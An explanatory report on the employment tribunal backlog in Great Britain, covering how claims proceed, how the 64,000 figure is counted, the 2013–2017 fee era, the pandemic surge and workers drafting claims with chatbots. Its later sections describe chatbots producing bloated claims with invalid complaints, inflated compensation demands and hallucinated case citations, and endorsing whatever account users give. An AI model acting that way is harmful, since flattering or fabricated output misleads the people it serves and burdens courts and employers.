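# AI-drafted claims and the backlog in Britain's employment tribunals

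## How an employment tribunal claim works and how the backlog is counted

Britain's employment tribunals had a record 64,000 unresolved single cases at the end of March 2026, according to *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* (Bernadette Tixon, International Business Times UK, 9 August 2026). Tixon wrote that judges see artificial intelligence increasingly adding to the strain on tribunals as workers use it to draft their claims.

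Employment tribunals are specialist courts that decide disputes between workers and employers. They began in 1965 as industrial tribunals and now handle more than 100 types of claim, the journalist Sian Harrison wrote in the *Law Gazette* in June 2026. The Donovan Report of 1968 described them as "easily accessible, informal, speedy and inexpensive". The rules still provide for informality and low cost, but the process is no longer speedy, and tribunals are now setting hearing dates in 2030.

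### From dismissal to final hearing

Suppose a care home dismisses a worker a few weeks after she reported unsafe staffing and asked for lighter duties because of a back condition. She might complain that the dismissal was unfair, that it punished her for a protected disclosure (a report of wrongdoing that meets the legal test for whistleblowing protection), and that it was disability discrimination. She can bring all three complaints in one claim. The average claim contains between two and three complaints, according to *Employment tribunals*, a briefing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft (Hornsey and Larter, 2026).

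Her length of service affects which complaints she can bring. An ordinary unfair dismissal claim requires two years in the job, falling to six months in January 2027. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims require no minimum service, so someone who loses a job in the first year will often have to present the case as one of those or drop it.

Before she can claim, she must normally contact Acas, the public Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, for early conciliation. A conciliator tries to get her and the employer to settle, though neither has to agree. If they do not settle, Acas issues a certificate, and she needs its number for her claim form. The traditional time limit for most claims is three months less a day from the dismissal, not counting the time Acas has the case. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lengthens the limit to six months, from October 2026 on the timetable that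 Hornsey and Larter gave in July. They also reported that Acas was taking up to three months to deal with potential claims, so fewer cases were likely to settle.

A worker makes a claim on a form called the ET1, where she names the parties, identifies the types of complaint and describes what happened. She can attach a longer document setting out her case, which a chatbot can write in minutes. Once the tribunal has accepted the form, it sends a copy to the employer, who normally has 28 days to answer on a form called the ET3. The employer's lawyer will usually respond to each allegation in turn, because leaving one unanswered is a risk.

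The tribunal sorts claims into tracks. Simple money claims, such as unpaid wages or holiday pay, go to the short track, where a judge can often finish the hearing in an hour or two. Ordinary unfair dismissal claims go to the standard track. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims go to the open track, which is for the most complex cases. The care worker's claim belongs on the open track.

That category makes up a large and apparently growing share of the work. In April 2023 the tribunals' president for England and Wales told the national user group, a regular meeting of tribunal leaders, officials, lawyers and advice bodies, that just over half of the single claims received were open track. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *ET NUG minutes 3 April 2023* (2024) also record that he believed such cases made up significantly more than half of the backlog, because they need longer hearings and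 wait longer for them. Three years later, the Cambridge Faculty of Law (2026) put discrimination and whistleblowing claims at up to 70% of cases received, in its announcement of a report by Catherine Barnard and Sarah Fraser Butlin, written with the backing of the Employment Lawyers Association.

In an open-track case the next step is usually a case management hearing, often by video or telephone. The judge works out with the parties what the claim is about and draws up a list of issues, which are the questions the tribunal must answer. For the care worker these might include whether her back condition counts as a disability in law, whether the employer knew of it, and whether her report about staffing was a protected disclosure and the main reason for her dismissal. The judge also orders each side to hand over documents and witness statements by set dates, and can strike out a complaint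 that has no reasonable prospect of success. A clear two-page claim keeps this hearing short, but if the attachment is long and names a dozen legal wrongs, the judge has to find the real complaints in it before anyone can prepare for trial.

At the final hearing, an employment judge, sometimes sitting with two lay members, hears the witnesses, decides who wins and then sets any compensation. Many claims end earlier because the parties settle or the claimant withdraws. The average time from receipt of a claim to its closure reached 59.6 weeks in April 2026, according to the insurer ARAG's analysis in Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*. That average includes claims that settle early, so a worker whose claim goes to a contested hearing should expect to wait a good deal longer.

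### No fee, little risk of costs, often no lawyer

Chatbots can draft documents for any court, but employment tribunals are more exposed to the effects than most because little besides the work of drafting limits what a claimant sends in.

It costs nothing to start a claim. The government charged fees from 2013 until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2017, and in 2025 David Lammy, the justice secretary, ruled out even a modest new fee, Harrison reported. Each side normally pays its own legal costs, whereas in the ordinary civil courts the loser generally pays much of the winner's. A tribunal judge can make a costs order, which requires one side to pay some of the other's legal costs, if a party has behaved unreasonably, abusively or disruptively, or if the case never had a reasonable prospect of success, but such orders are exceptional. The lack of a fee and the rarity of costs orders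 may make the tribunals particularly vulnerable to a rise in AI-generated claims, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*.

Many claimants are also litigants in person, people who conduct their own case without a lawyer or other representative. Legal aid is limited, and Thomson Reuters notes that many workers and small businesses cannot afford a lawyer and go through the process alone. Research by the Work Rights Centre, a charity that helps migrant and disadvantaged workers, found that the lack of free and accessible employment advice had pushed many people to build their cases with AI tools. Labour Hub's *‘Four years for a hearing’* (2026) summarised this research in May.

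The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for April to June suspended the annual data on representation, compensation and costs awards because the ministry had not yet combined the records from the tribunals' old and new case management systems. There are therefore no current official figures to show whether the share of claimants without a lawyer has risen since chatbots arrived, or how often tribunals now order costs.

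The argument about incentives is still strong. A litigant without a lawyer pays no tribunal fee and no hourly legal charges, so the length of her claim used to be limited mainly by her own time, knowledge and stamina. A chatbot relaxes that limit, but the employer still pays someone to answer the document and a judge still has to read it. The same tool helps a worker with a good case who could not otherwise have put it into words. The incentives alone cannot establish how many extra claims chatbots produce.

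### What the 64,000 counts

The Ministry of Justice's official quarterly tribunal statistics use four main terms. A single claim is one person's claim against an employer. A multiple claim is one of a group that two or more people bring over the same facts, usually against the same employer, and that the tribunal manages together under a lead case. Receipts are the claims that the tribunal accepts in a period, excluding any forms it rejects. Disposals are the claims closed in that period for any reason, whether by settlement, withdrawal, strike-out or judgment.

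The open caseload is the number of claims accepted and not yet closed on the last day of the quarter. The press calls this the backlog, but not every case in it is late. A claim that arrived on 30 March 2026 counts towards the 64,000, as does one that has waited three years. Even a well-staffed tribunal would have thousands of open cases. The evidence of trouble is that the caseload grew over the year to March 2026, as claims came in faster than the tribunals closed them.

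The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for January to March gives 64,000 open single claims and 467,000 open multiple claims at the end of March. The total is 531,000, which some reports describe as "more than half a million". The multiple claims are grouped under 7,500 lead cases, an average of about 62 claims per case.

The smaller number is the better guide to judges' workload and to any effect of AI drafting. One ruling or settlement can dispose of thousands of multiple claims at once, as happened when equal pay claims against Glasgow City Council were settled and then withdrawn between November 2023 and March 2024. In December 2021 a single judgment dismissed 48,000 claims against British Airways that the claimants had withdrawn over several years. The old case management system had made these claims hard to close, so they had stayed in the open caseload even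 though no one was waiting for a hearing. A claim that a worker drafts alone with a chatbot will normally be counted as a single claim. Single claims rose by 55% in the year to March 2026, compared with 5% for multiple claims.

### Why other published figures differ

Most backlog figures that do not match the ministry's come from a second series, the monthly management information published by HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts and tribunals. On 12 March 2026, HMCTS (2026) gave an open caseload of 68,192 for January, under a column heading that mentioned only "Employment Tribunals". *Record backlog at the Employment Tribunal in England and Wales* (2026), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, soon repeated the figure to employers without explaining what the "cases" were. In May 2026 HMCTS changed the heading to "Single and Lead Multiple Claims". The monthly series counts every single claim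 plus one case for each group of claims, so its total is several thousand higher than the ministry's single-claim figure.

HMCTS also revises earlier months with each release. By the edition of 10 September 2026, it had lowered January's count from 68,192 to 64,052. Cases closed in January but recorded late explain only a little of the reduction. The September edition also took about 3,200 off the count for July 2025, which suggests that most of the reduction came from correcting older records. The revised January figure also rounds to 64,000, but it covers a different date and includes lead cases.

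The table sets the monthly figures beside the ministry's quarterly ones. The ministry rounds its figures, so the sums in the last column are approximate.

| Month | HMCTS, March edition | HMCTS, May edition | HMCTS, September edition | Ministry: single claims | Ministry: single claims plus lead cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 64,871 | 63,448 | 60,976 | 58,000 | 65,400 |
| January 2026 | 68,192 | 66,660 | 64,052 | no figure | no figure |
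| March 2026 | not yet out | 71,922 | 69,020 | 64,000 | 71,500 |
| June 2026 | not yet out | not yet out | 76,902 | 70,000 | 77,600 |

The Work Rights Centre's count of "over 65,000" open cases, which Labour Hub reported, probably comes from the December row. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for October to December 2025 lists 58,000 single claims and 7,400 lead cases, which add up to 65,400. The Cambridge Faculty of Law's May 2026 figure of "almost 60,000" seems to count only the 58,000 single claims, the latest quarterly figure at the time.

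The Ministry of Justice warns that the two series may not match, which doesn't mean that either is wrong. According to its *Tribunals statistics* page, the quarterly figures go through quality checks and are revised once a year, in June, while management information reflects the best data on the day of release. The monthly series is more recent, with a July 2026 figure of 79,336 available by September, but less settled. The quarterly single-claim count is safer for comparisons over time. In early December 2026 its latest value was 70,000, for the end of June.

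Reported growth rates for the backlog depend partly on the starting count. The tribunals' president quoted 45,000 open single claims for March 2025 in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Minutes 7 October 2025* (2025), and International Business Times UK used the same starting point. A rise from 45,000 to 64,000 is 42%, the figure Hornsey and Larter published. The ministry had since revised the March 2025 count downwards, so its 55% implies a starting point of about 41,000. The 55% figure is the like-for-like comparison. The 16% growth in Harrison's article matches the ministry's figure for all tribunals, including those for immigration and benefit appeals.

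### Databases, overcounting and territory

The revisions result from changes in the tribunals' computer systems. The tribunals moved to a new database between March and May 2021, and the ministry has no employment tribunal data for April to June of that year, so there is no full-year total for 2021/22. In July 2022, single cases began moving in stages to another platform, called Reform. For a time, the ministry combined data from the old and new systems using a temporary method that overcounted claims and open cases. Starting with the July to September 2025 quarter, it merged the two sets of records, and it corrected the earlier figures.

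The Ministry of Justice estimates that the open caseload of single claims and lead cases may still be overcounted by about 3%, which would bring the 64,000 down to roughly 62,000. This possible error is larger than the one from rounding to the nearest thousand. Even the lower figure would be a record, since the previous peak, in late 2020, was 44,000.

The figures cover England, Wales and Scotland, according to the catalogue entry for the Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunal and EAT Statistics*, though headlines often say "UK" or, as BCLP's did, "England and Wales". Scotland has a separate tribunal president from England and Wales, but their cases are counted together. The 64,000 excludes cases from Northern Ireland, which has its own industrial tribunals and a Fair Employment Tribunal.

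The statistics are least detailed on what the claims contain. The ministry can break down complaints by type only for single cases on the Reform platform, which held 37,000 of the 64,000 single cases open at the end of March 2026. Neither the quarterly nor the monthly series records whether a claimant used AI.

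## 2013 to 2022: fees, their abolition and the pandemic backlog

The number of employment tribunal claims rose and fell sharply long before people could use chatbots to draft them. The biggest swing followed the coalition government's introduction of fees on 29 July 2013. Claiming had previously been free, and the new fees depended on the type of claim.

A simple money claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost £390, with £160 due on filing and £230 before the hearing. Unfair dismissal and discrimination claims cost £1,200. The care worker dismissed after reporting unsafe staffing would have paid £250 with her claim form and another £950 before her final hearing. The government's barristers could not explain how ministers had arrived at these amounts, according to the UK Supreme Court judgment that ended the fees, *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017).

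Poorer claimants could apply for remission, which waived or reduced the fee. But a claimant with £3,000 in savings, including a partner's, got no remission on either fee, however low the household's income. The government had expected about three-quarters of claimants to get some help. The share who did was very low at first and had reached only about 29% by 2016.

### How far claims fell

Workers brought 13,491 single claims in January to March 2013, and 4,969 in October to December, the first full quarter with fees. The total for January to March 2014 was 5,619, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Annual Figure Reveals Significant Fall Of 20,000* (2014). That was 58% lower than a year earlier.

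The journalist Moss (2014) reported in *Tribunal claims remain dramatically down for third consecutive quarter* that the next quarter's figure was lower still, at 3,792, down 70% on the year. Early conciliation through Acas had begun in April 2014, and Moss described it as a significant contributor to the fall. The 58% drop is therefore a better guide to the effect of fees, though an imperfect one, because new procedural rules took effect alongside the fees, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunals Statistics Quarterly January to March 2014* (2014), and the economy was improving. In a later review, the government estimated that the better economy would have cut single claims by only about 8%.

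Officials had expected a much smaller fall in claims. They assumed in their forecasts that each £100 of fee would reduce claims by 1% to 5%, or by no more than 20% for a £390 claim. Over the long term, claims fell by 66% to 70% overall, and £390 claims fell more steeply than £1,200 claims.

This was because workers weighed the fee against what they stood to win. Paying £390 to recover £500 in wages makes sense only for someone almost certain to win and be paid. A government study from just before the fees found that only about half of successful claimants received their award in full, even after enforcement. Small awards became much rarer once fees began. The share of successful race discrimination claims that ended in an award below £3,000 fell from 34% in 2012/13 to 8% in 2015/16.

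Ministers had also hoped that fees would deter weak claims and encourage early settlement. A smaller proportion of claims succeeded after the fees came in, so they do not seem to have deterred mainly weak claims. Acas settled 33% of claims in the year before fees and 31% in 2015/16, and some employers delayed negotiating to see whether the worker would pay the fee. If higher costs keep out strong and weak claims alike, AI drafting may bring in more of both by making claims cheaper to prepare.

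### The UNISON ruling

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and lost in the lower courts. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2015 that the number of claims had fallen sharply, but held that it could not safely conclude that people were unable to afford to claim, because they might have chosen not to spend the money.

The Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in July 2017. Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, said the Act that allowed the Lord Chancellor to set tribunal fees did not authorise him to prevent people from reaching a tribunal. The fees were therefore unlawful if they created a real risk of doing that. UNISON, which brought the case, did not have to produce a particular worker who had been unable to claim because of the fees. Lord Reed reasoned that the fall in claims was so large and lasting that a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable. He added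 that workers rarely have a free choice about going to a tribunal. Someone who has just lost a job is often under practical pressure to claim, so a fall in claims is stronger evidence that people cannot afford to pay than a fall in sales of an ordinary product.

The court assessed affordability using a hypothetical couple who had two children and both worked full time on the minimum wage. Their income was already £231 a month below what researchers judged necessary for an acceptable living standard, and a claim with fees of £1,200 would have cost them £770 after remission. The government argued that they could find the money by giving up spending on items such as clothes and social activities for about a month. Lord Reed held that access to a tribunal could not depend on families making such sacrifices. He also held that a fee can block access even when a worker can afford it, if it makes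 a small claim pointless to pursue.

The government's remaining defence was that the fees were necessary to raise money, encourage settlement and discourage weak claims. The evidence pointed against the last two points. Fees also recovered less than a fifth of the tribunals' costs, when officials had forecast about a third. The UK Supreme Court concluded that the government had "greatly underestimated" how sensitive claimants were to price, and that lower fees might have raised just as much.

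The courts disagreed about whether workers were unable or unwilling to pay the fees. Either way, the number of claims depended heavily on what it cost to bring one.

### A slower recovery

Claims rose again after the ruling, but much more slowly than they had fallen. In April to June 2019, nearly two years after fees ended, tribunals received about 8,500 single claims, still a third below the roughly 12,600 in the same quarter of 2013. The quarterly figure reached about 10,600 by the end of 2019. Early conciliation, which had stayed in place, may explain part of the gap. Some workers may also have still believed they would have to pay.

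By March 2023 the government had spent £18.7 million refunding people who had paid fees, according to the Ministry of Justice. The open caseload grew as the number of claims rose again, and the Ministry's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly, January to March 2021* (2021) dates the start of this long rise to the abolition of fees.

### How cheap drafting differs from a free claim

The fee years suggest that many workers with grievances do not bring claims when doing so costs too much for what they might gain. Some are probably also deterred because they find the form and the law daunting, and a chatbot could lead them to claim by reducing the effort involved.

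The size of the response to fees should not be used to estimate the effect of easier drafting, though. The tribunal had to reject any form that arrived without the fee or an application for remission. Difficulty with drafting never blocked a claim in this way, and since 2017 a worker has been able to submit a short, badly written one for free. There is also no obvious way to convert the effort a chatbot saves her into pounds and compare it with £1,200 in fees.

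Fees and chatbots also affect different claims. The fees affected small wage claims most. A chatbot saves little time on a claim for a week's holiday pay, which needs only a few lines, but much more on a discrimination claim that draws on months of events and several legal tests. It also supplies legal language, so it can change what a claim contains as well as whether the worker brings it. If AI drafting has a large effect, most of the extra claims should be open-track, and claims that workers would have brought anyway should get longer.

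The effect of fees was easy to detect because everyone started paying on the same day. Workers took up chatbots gradually.

The online claim form is in some ways a closer parallel, since it made claiming easier without changing the price. The share of claims with no representative recorded rose from 21% in 2018/19 to 32% in 2019/20. The Ministry of Justice suggested in its *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly, April to June 2020* that claimants might be taking advantage of the online system. The share is a rough measure, because it counts every form on which the claimant left the representative's details blank. It then levelled off, and the ministry put it at 31% in 2022/23. Nearly a third of claimants therefore already appeared to be starting their cases alone when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

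### The pandemic peak

The next surge came from job losses and disruption at work. From April to June 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, tribunals received 10,000 single claims, 18% more than a year earlier. They closed 4,500, down 21%. The open caseload reached 37,000, passing the previous peak of 36,000 in summer 2009.

Claims kept rising while restrictions limited the number of hearings. In July to September, receipts were 13% higher than a year before and disposals were 7% lower, according to the Ministry of Justice. *Increase in tribunal figures*, by the trade union law firm Thompsons, reported 13,200 single claims in October to December, which was the busiest quarter of the pandemic. That was more than 1,000 a week, compared with about 750 before the pandemic. By the end of December there were 44,000 open single claims, a record that stood until 2025.

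The surge in claims was short. New claims dropped to 9,100 in the first quarter of 2021. The ministry thought this might reflect the furlough scheme, under which the government paid much of the wages of workers whose jobs were on hold. The open caseload stayed at about 44,000 because tribunals closed only 7,300 claims that quarter.

Much of the pandemic backlog seems to have consisted of fairly short cases. Judges could hear wage, notice and holiday pay claims by video, and the tribunals had about twice as many virtual hearing rooms as physical ones. The president for England and Wales said this had helped to reduce the backlog (Employment Tribunals (England & Wales), *48th Meeting of National User Group*, 2023). The 190 new judges who joined in 2021 also started with simpler work, because their initial training covered only unfair dismissal and money claims. These judges could not hear discrimination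 or whistleblowing detriment cases until they had finished a second course, which began in autumn 2022. The remaining cases were therefore disproportionately long ones.

### How low the backlog fell

The official count of open single claims was 45,000 at the end of September 2022, up from 43,000 in June, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Rising Employment Tribunal backlog* (2022). Tribunals received 7,800 single claims that quarter and closed 7,100, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Law gave a much lower figure of 32,000 outstanding claims for autumn 2022.

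The 32,000 most likely comes from figures that the ministry corrected later. The tribunals' president already believed that the 45,000 published for December 2022 was at least 10% to 15% too high because of the change of database in 2021. The published count then fell by 8,000 to 37,000 in March 2023, although tribunals closed only 900 more single claims than they received that quarter. The statistics left out cases on the newer Reform system, but there were fewer than 2,000 of those even by June. Most of the drop must therefore have come from corrections to the records.

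The backlog probably shrank after the pandemic, but the recorded fall from 44,000 to 32,000 cases is not a reliable measure of the decline. The first figure comes from the old database and the second from its replacement, and the Ministry of Justice advised caution in comparing results from before and after the change.

### Whether 2025/26 has a precedent

Tribunals received 50,000 single claims in 2025/26. It is hard to tell from financial-year totals whether that is unusual, because fees began partway through 2013/14 and there is no total for 2021/22. The table therefore gives figures for individual quarters, multiplied by four to show a yearly rate. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes reported a year later, and the rest are as first published.

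| Quarter | Single claims received | Yearly rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2013 | 13,491 | 54,000 | No fees |
| April to June 2013 | about 12,600 | 51,000 | Last full quarter before fees |
| October to December 2013 | 4,969 | 20,000 | First full quarter with fees |
| April to June 2014 | 3,792 | 15,000 | Fees and early conciliation |
| April to June 2019 | about 8,500 | 34,000 | Fees abolished |
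| October to December 2019 | about 10,600 | 42,000 | Before the pandemic |
| April to June 2020 | 10,000 | 40,000 | First lockdown |
| October to December 2020 | 13,200 | 53,000 | Pandemic peak |
| January to March 2021 | 9,100 | 36,000 | Furlough and lockdown |
| April to June 2021 | no data | no data | Change of database |
| January to March 2022 | 8,100 | 32,000 | Restrictions ending |
| July to September 2022 | 7,800 | 31,000 | Last full quarter before ChatGPT |

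The yearly rates are approximate because claims vary with the season, but the president's count of 30,907 for all of 2022 is consistent with the last two rows.

Claims arrived slightly faster in early 2013 than they did on average in 2025/26, so the recent level has a precedent. The pandemic is a weaker comparison, because the high pandemic rate lasted for one quarter, while 2025/26 averaged nearly as much over a full year. The final quarter of 2025/26 brought 15,000 single claims, according to the Ministry of Justice, more than any quarter in the table. Workers in early 2013 also didn't have to go through early conciliation before claiming, so 50,000 claims in 2025/26 probably represent more workplace disputes than 50,000 would have in 2013.

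## 2023 to 2025: workers start drafting claims with chatbots

Workers could use ChatGPT to draft tribunal claims as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022, but nobody counted how many did. The best dated evidence of when tribunal leaders began to notice comes from the minutes of the tribunals' two national user groups, one for England and Wales and one for Scotland. The England and Wales group includes the Trades Union Congress, the Confederation of British Industry and Citizens Advice, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *National user group*, so both workers and employers had representatives who could raise a problem.

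### What tribunal leaders noticed, and when

AI drafting did not come up at the National User Group meeting for England and Wales on 15 April 2024. Judge Barry Clarke, the president, talked about recruiting judges, a new computer system and waiting times, according to Employment Tribunals (England & Wales)'s *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2024). No one raised it on 30 September 2024 either, although Clarke welcomed Danae Shell as a new member. Shell was chief executive of Valla, a company that uses AI to help workers run their own claims, according to the minutes from Employment Tribunals (England & Wales).

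Two days later the Scottish group discussed AI only in relation to the tribunals' online register of judgments. Employment Tribunals (Scotland) (2024) recorded that Judge Susan Walker, the Scottish president, described growing concern that machine-learning tools could harvest the register's contents.

The minutes of the Scottish meeting of 10 April 2025 also record no remark on AI drafting. Acas told the meeting that tribunal cases had risen by about 28% in the year to March, mainly in discrimination and whistleblowing, according to Employment Tribunals (Scotland) (2025). A chatbot saves a worker the most effort in these claims, but the minutes don't link the rise to chatbots. A joint meeting on 14 May dealt with the online system. Officials advised users to write long passages in a separate document and paste them into the claim form in case the system failed (Employment Tribunals, *Minutes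 of the Joint National User Group meeting*, 2025), and workers can paste in a chatbot's text the same way.

In April 2025, senior judges warned in guidance for all courts and tribunals that unrepresented litigants were using AI chatbots, according to New Law Journal's *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges* (2025).

Both employment tribunal presidents raised the subject within a week of each other that autumn. On 1 October 2025 Walker told the Scottish group that "AI is also being used to draft claims", according to Employment Tribunals (Scotland) (2025). She gave it as one of several reasons why more cases involving people without lawyers needed very long hearings. Hearings of ten days or more were no longer seen as unusual. Her other reasons included the large number of allegations in each case and more claimants whose mental health or learning difficulties required adjustments.

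On 7 October, Clarke told the national user group that judges were seeing more unrepresented parties use AI to draft "overly-complex claims, responses and applications", according to Employment Tribunals (England & Wales)'s *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025). He thought this might be producing more applications for interim relief, an emergency order that keeps a dismissed worker employed or paid until the full hearing. He said it might also explain a rise in requests for tribunals to reconsider their decisions and, especially, in inflated schedules of loss, which set out the compensation claimants want. Clarke understood why people without access to legal advice would turn to a public chatbot, but he said this was putting a new form of pressure on the tribunals. He had set up a working group of judges to consider the opportunities and challenges.

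His mention of responses suggests that some employers without lawyers were using chatbots too, since it is employers who file them.

Neither president gave a number, and both had other explanations for the growing complexity. Clarke told the same meeting that open-track cases had risen to 60% of new claims, from about 30% ten to 15 years earlier. He had already put the share at just over half in April 2023, so most of the rise happened before chatbots could have had much influence.

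Clarke said AI use is usually obvious, "at least at the moment". But judges are most likely to spot it in drafts that are bloated or wrong. A chatbot draft that a worker has checked and cut down may look like any other competent claim. Judges therefore probably miss some AI use, and their impressions are probably skewed towards the bad examples.

Employers and their lawyers reported similar things. HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk*, published while the Employment Rights Bill was still going through Parliament, reported that Ailie Murray, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, said her team was increasingly seeing employees draft claims with AI. Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* reported that in November 2025 one in three HR managers in a law firm's survey had dealt with a tribunal claim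 or other litigation that they believed an employee had prepared with AI. This figure doesn't show what share of claims involved AI, because a manager who suspected it in one claim out of 20 would count the same as one who suspected it in all of them.

### How a page of facts becomes a long claim

The example of the care worker dismissed after reporting unsafe staffing can show how this happens. She is invented, as are all the details and figures that follow.

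She worked at the home for eight months on £24,000 a year. One evening she types a page of facts into a free chatbot and asks it to write her tribunal claim. The page includes the dates of her staffing report and her request for lighter duties, three remarks her manager made about her back, two shifts the manager took away, and her dismissal.

A minute later she has 14 pages. Her facts reappear as a long narrative, followed by eight legal complaints:

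- ordinary unfair dismissal
- dismissal for whistleblowing
- other mistreatment for whistleblowing
- direct disability discrimination
- discrimination arising from disability
- failure to make reasonable adjustments
- harassment
- victimisation

The draft also cites 11 cases and ends with a demand for £171,250.

Some of this helps her. The complaint about reasonable adjustments may well be sound, and she would not have known what to call it. But she cannot claim ordinary unfair dismissal, which requires two years' service. Victimisation means punishing someone for complaining about discrimination, and nothing on her page of facts suggests she had made such a complaint before her dismissal.

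Other complaints repeat the same events under a second or third legal label. Her page describes six incidents: the three remarks, the two lost shifts and the dismissal. If the draft calls each of them direct discrimination, harassment and victimisation, the tribunal has 18 questions to decide instead of six, because each label has its own test. For direct discrimination, the tribunal asks whether the employer treated her worse than it would have treated someone without her disability. For harassment, it asks whether the conduct violated her dignity or created a hostile environment for her, or was meant to.

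The chatbot's figure of £171,250 included £72,000 for three years without work, £50,000 for injury to feelings and £15,000 in aggravated damages, an extra award for especially bad conduct. The sum of these was then increased by 25% on the basis that the employer had ignored the Acas code on disciplinary procedures. The worker found a similar job after four months, so her lost pay is £8,000. A tribunal that found in her favour might add £10,000 for injury to feelings.

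The employer's solicitor now has to take the manager through six incidents, answer each one under each heading, and look up 11 cases. Some may be hallucinated citations, meaning the cases do not exist or do not support the point they are cited for. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* describes a real case in which a claimant without a lawyer cited 46 cases. Nine were fictitious, and he had misrepresented the other 37. The law firm, acting for the employer, had to search databases and draw up a table of the errors for the tribunal, which later ordered him to pay costs.

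The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper says claimants without lawyers used to send in short, often emotional accounts of their main complaints. It now sees people turn a few bullet points into dense documents full of legal terms, and says HR staff and solicitors spend hours looking for the real issues in them.

The judge has to do much the same at the case management hearing. She asks the care worker what each complaint means, and the worker may not know because she did not write it. The barrister Shaniqua McKenzie observed in *AI-Generated Claims in the Employment Tribunal* that AI-drafted claims can look comprehensive but often lack legal structure and factual precision. A vague allegation takes longer to deal with than a clear one because someone first has to establish when the alleged events happened and who was involved.

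Judges have limited ways to cut a claim down. Walker told the Scottish group in October 2025 that applications to strike out a claim for unreasonable conduct would rarely succeed, given the case law. When a claim contained many allegations, judges in London South, the region with the longest waits, were discussing with parties whether to try only a selection of them first. Any complaint that reaches the final hearing needs evidence, a finding and written or spoken reasons.

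The table gives illustrative hours for the work. The first column is for a two-page claim that the care worker writes herself, and the second is for the 14-page claim she drafts with a chatbot. In the third, she also uses a chatbot, but asks it for two pages in date order and removes the complaints that do not fit.

| Task | Two pages, no chatbot | 14 pages, chatbot | Two pages, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
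| Worker writes the claim | 8 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Employer's solicitor answers it | 6 hours | 18 hours | 5 hours |
| Judge reads it and settles the list of issues | 2 hours | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Judge hears the case and gives a decision | 20 hours | 32 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | 36 hours | 57 hours | 29 hours |

The 14-page draft saves the worker six hours but adds 27 hours to the combined work of the solicitor and the judge. The time for hearing and deciding the case is needed only if it reaches a final hearing, and most cases don't. But the solicitor has to answer almost any claim the employer defends, and a judge usually has to sort out the issues in an open-track claim. The short draft saves everyone time. The extra work comes from the draft's length and the number of complaints, and a chatbot can reduce both if the worker knows to ask.

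She has little reason to ask. A longer document is no extra trouble for her, and without legal training she can't easily tell which complaints to drop. She might lose the case if she leaves out a good one, and she sees no harm in including bad ones.

The time a judge spends on one claim delays others. In October 2024 Walker told the Scottish group that a judge who is writing a decision cannot hear other cases. Tribunal offices also had little capacity to handle extra letters and applications. In September 2024 the Welsh office had about 500 unread emails, and its senior judge asked users to write only when necessary.

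A high compensation figure may also make a case harder to settle. Suppose the care home offers £12,000 through Acas, which is two-thirds of the £18,000 she might realistically win but only 7% of the £171,250 in her claim. Penningtons Manches Cooper argues that chatbots tend to endorse whatever account a user gives them, and that overconfident claimants then refuse reasonable offers. This is plausible, but Acas's overall results had not shown a drop in settlements by autumn 2025. Acas told the Scottish group on 1 October that it was resolving 78% of tribunal cases, compared with 76% in 2024.

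### What workers gain

Without a chatbot, the care worker might have read about the two-year rule for unfair dismissal and given up. The chatbot can explain that the rule does not apply to her other complaints, and tell her the deadline and that she must contact Acas before claiming. It can do this for free and at any hour, while she still has time to claim. Her case would add to the open caseload, but tribunals exist to hear sound complaints, so a rise in claims is not in itself evidence of misuse.

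About 65% of workers can't afford a lawyer, according to *Scaling Justice* by Markovich and Rooney, which uses a salary of £55,000 as a common threshold for affording one. The paper gives the example of a hospitality worker owed £1,500 in wages, who has a 92% chance of representing herself. A lawyer could easily cost more than she is owed.

Maya Markovich runs a trade association for legal technology and Holly Rooney runs Yerty, a company that offers claimants AI guidance, so both have an interest in the argument. Their data are still useful. Yerty examined 2,721 decisions in which tribunals had struck out claims. Most of these claimants had stopped engaging with the process, and only 6% of the claims were struck out for having no reasonable prospect of success. This suggests that help with deadlines and letters could save many claims. The 6% figure is poor evidence that few claims are weak,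 because many weak claims end in a settlement, a withdrawal or a loss at a hearing instead of being struck out.

Markovich and Rooney reported that claimants who represented themselves at a hearing won 44% of the time, compared with 52% for those with lawyers. The two groups may have brought different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much a lawyer helps. But the 44% win rate does show that many people who represent themselves have good cases.

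Many more workers could claim than do. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimates that employers' breaches of employment law affect 12.4 million workers a year, according to Tech.eu's *UK startup Valla raises £2M to increase access to employment law* (2025). The 50,000 single claims of 2025/26 amount to about one for every 250 of those workers. The foundation is an investor in Valla, and many breaches are presumably too small to be worth a claim. Even so, if chatbots led one more in every thousand of these workers to claim, the tribunals would receive about 12,000 extra claims a year, an increase of nearly a quarter on 2025/26. A modest improvement in access to justice could therefore put heavy pressure on the tribunals, even if every new claim were sound.

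Workers can also use chatbots to understand what the tribunal sends them, which makes no extra work for the employer or the judge. Walker said in October 2024 that she suspected many litigants in person did not really understand tribunal judgments. She said a team reviewing the information on the tribunals' online portals had suggested simpler wording, but the suggestions were often too misleading or incomplete to use. A worker who struggles with formal English can ask a chatbot what an order requires her to do and by when, though she should check the answer against the order.

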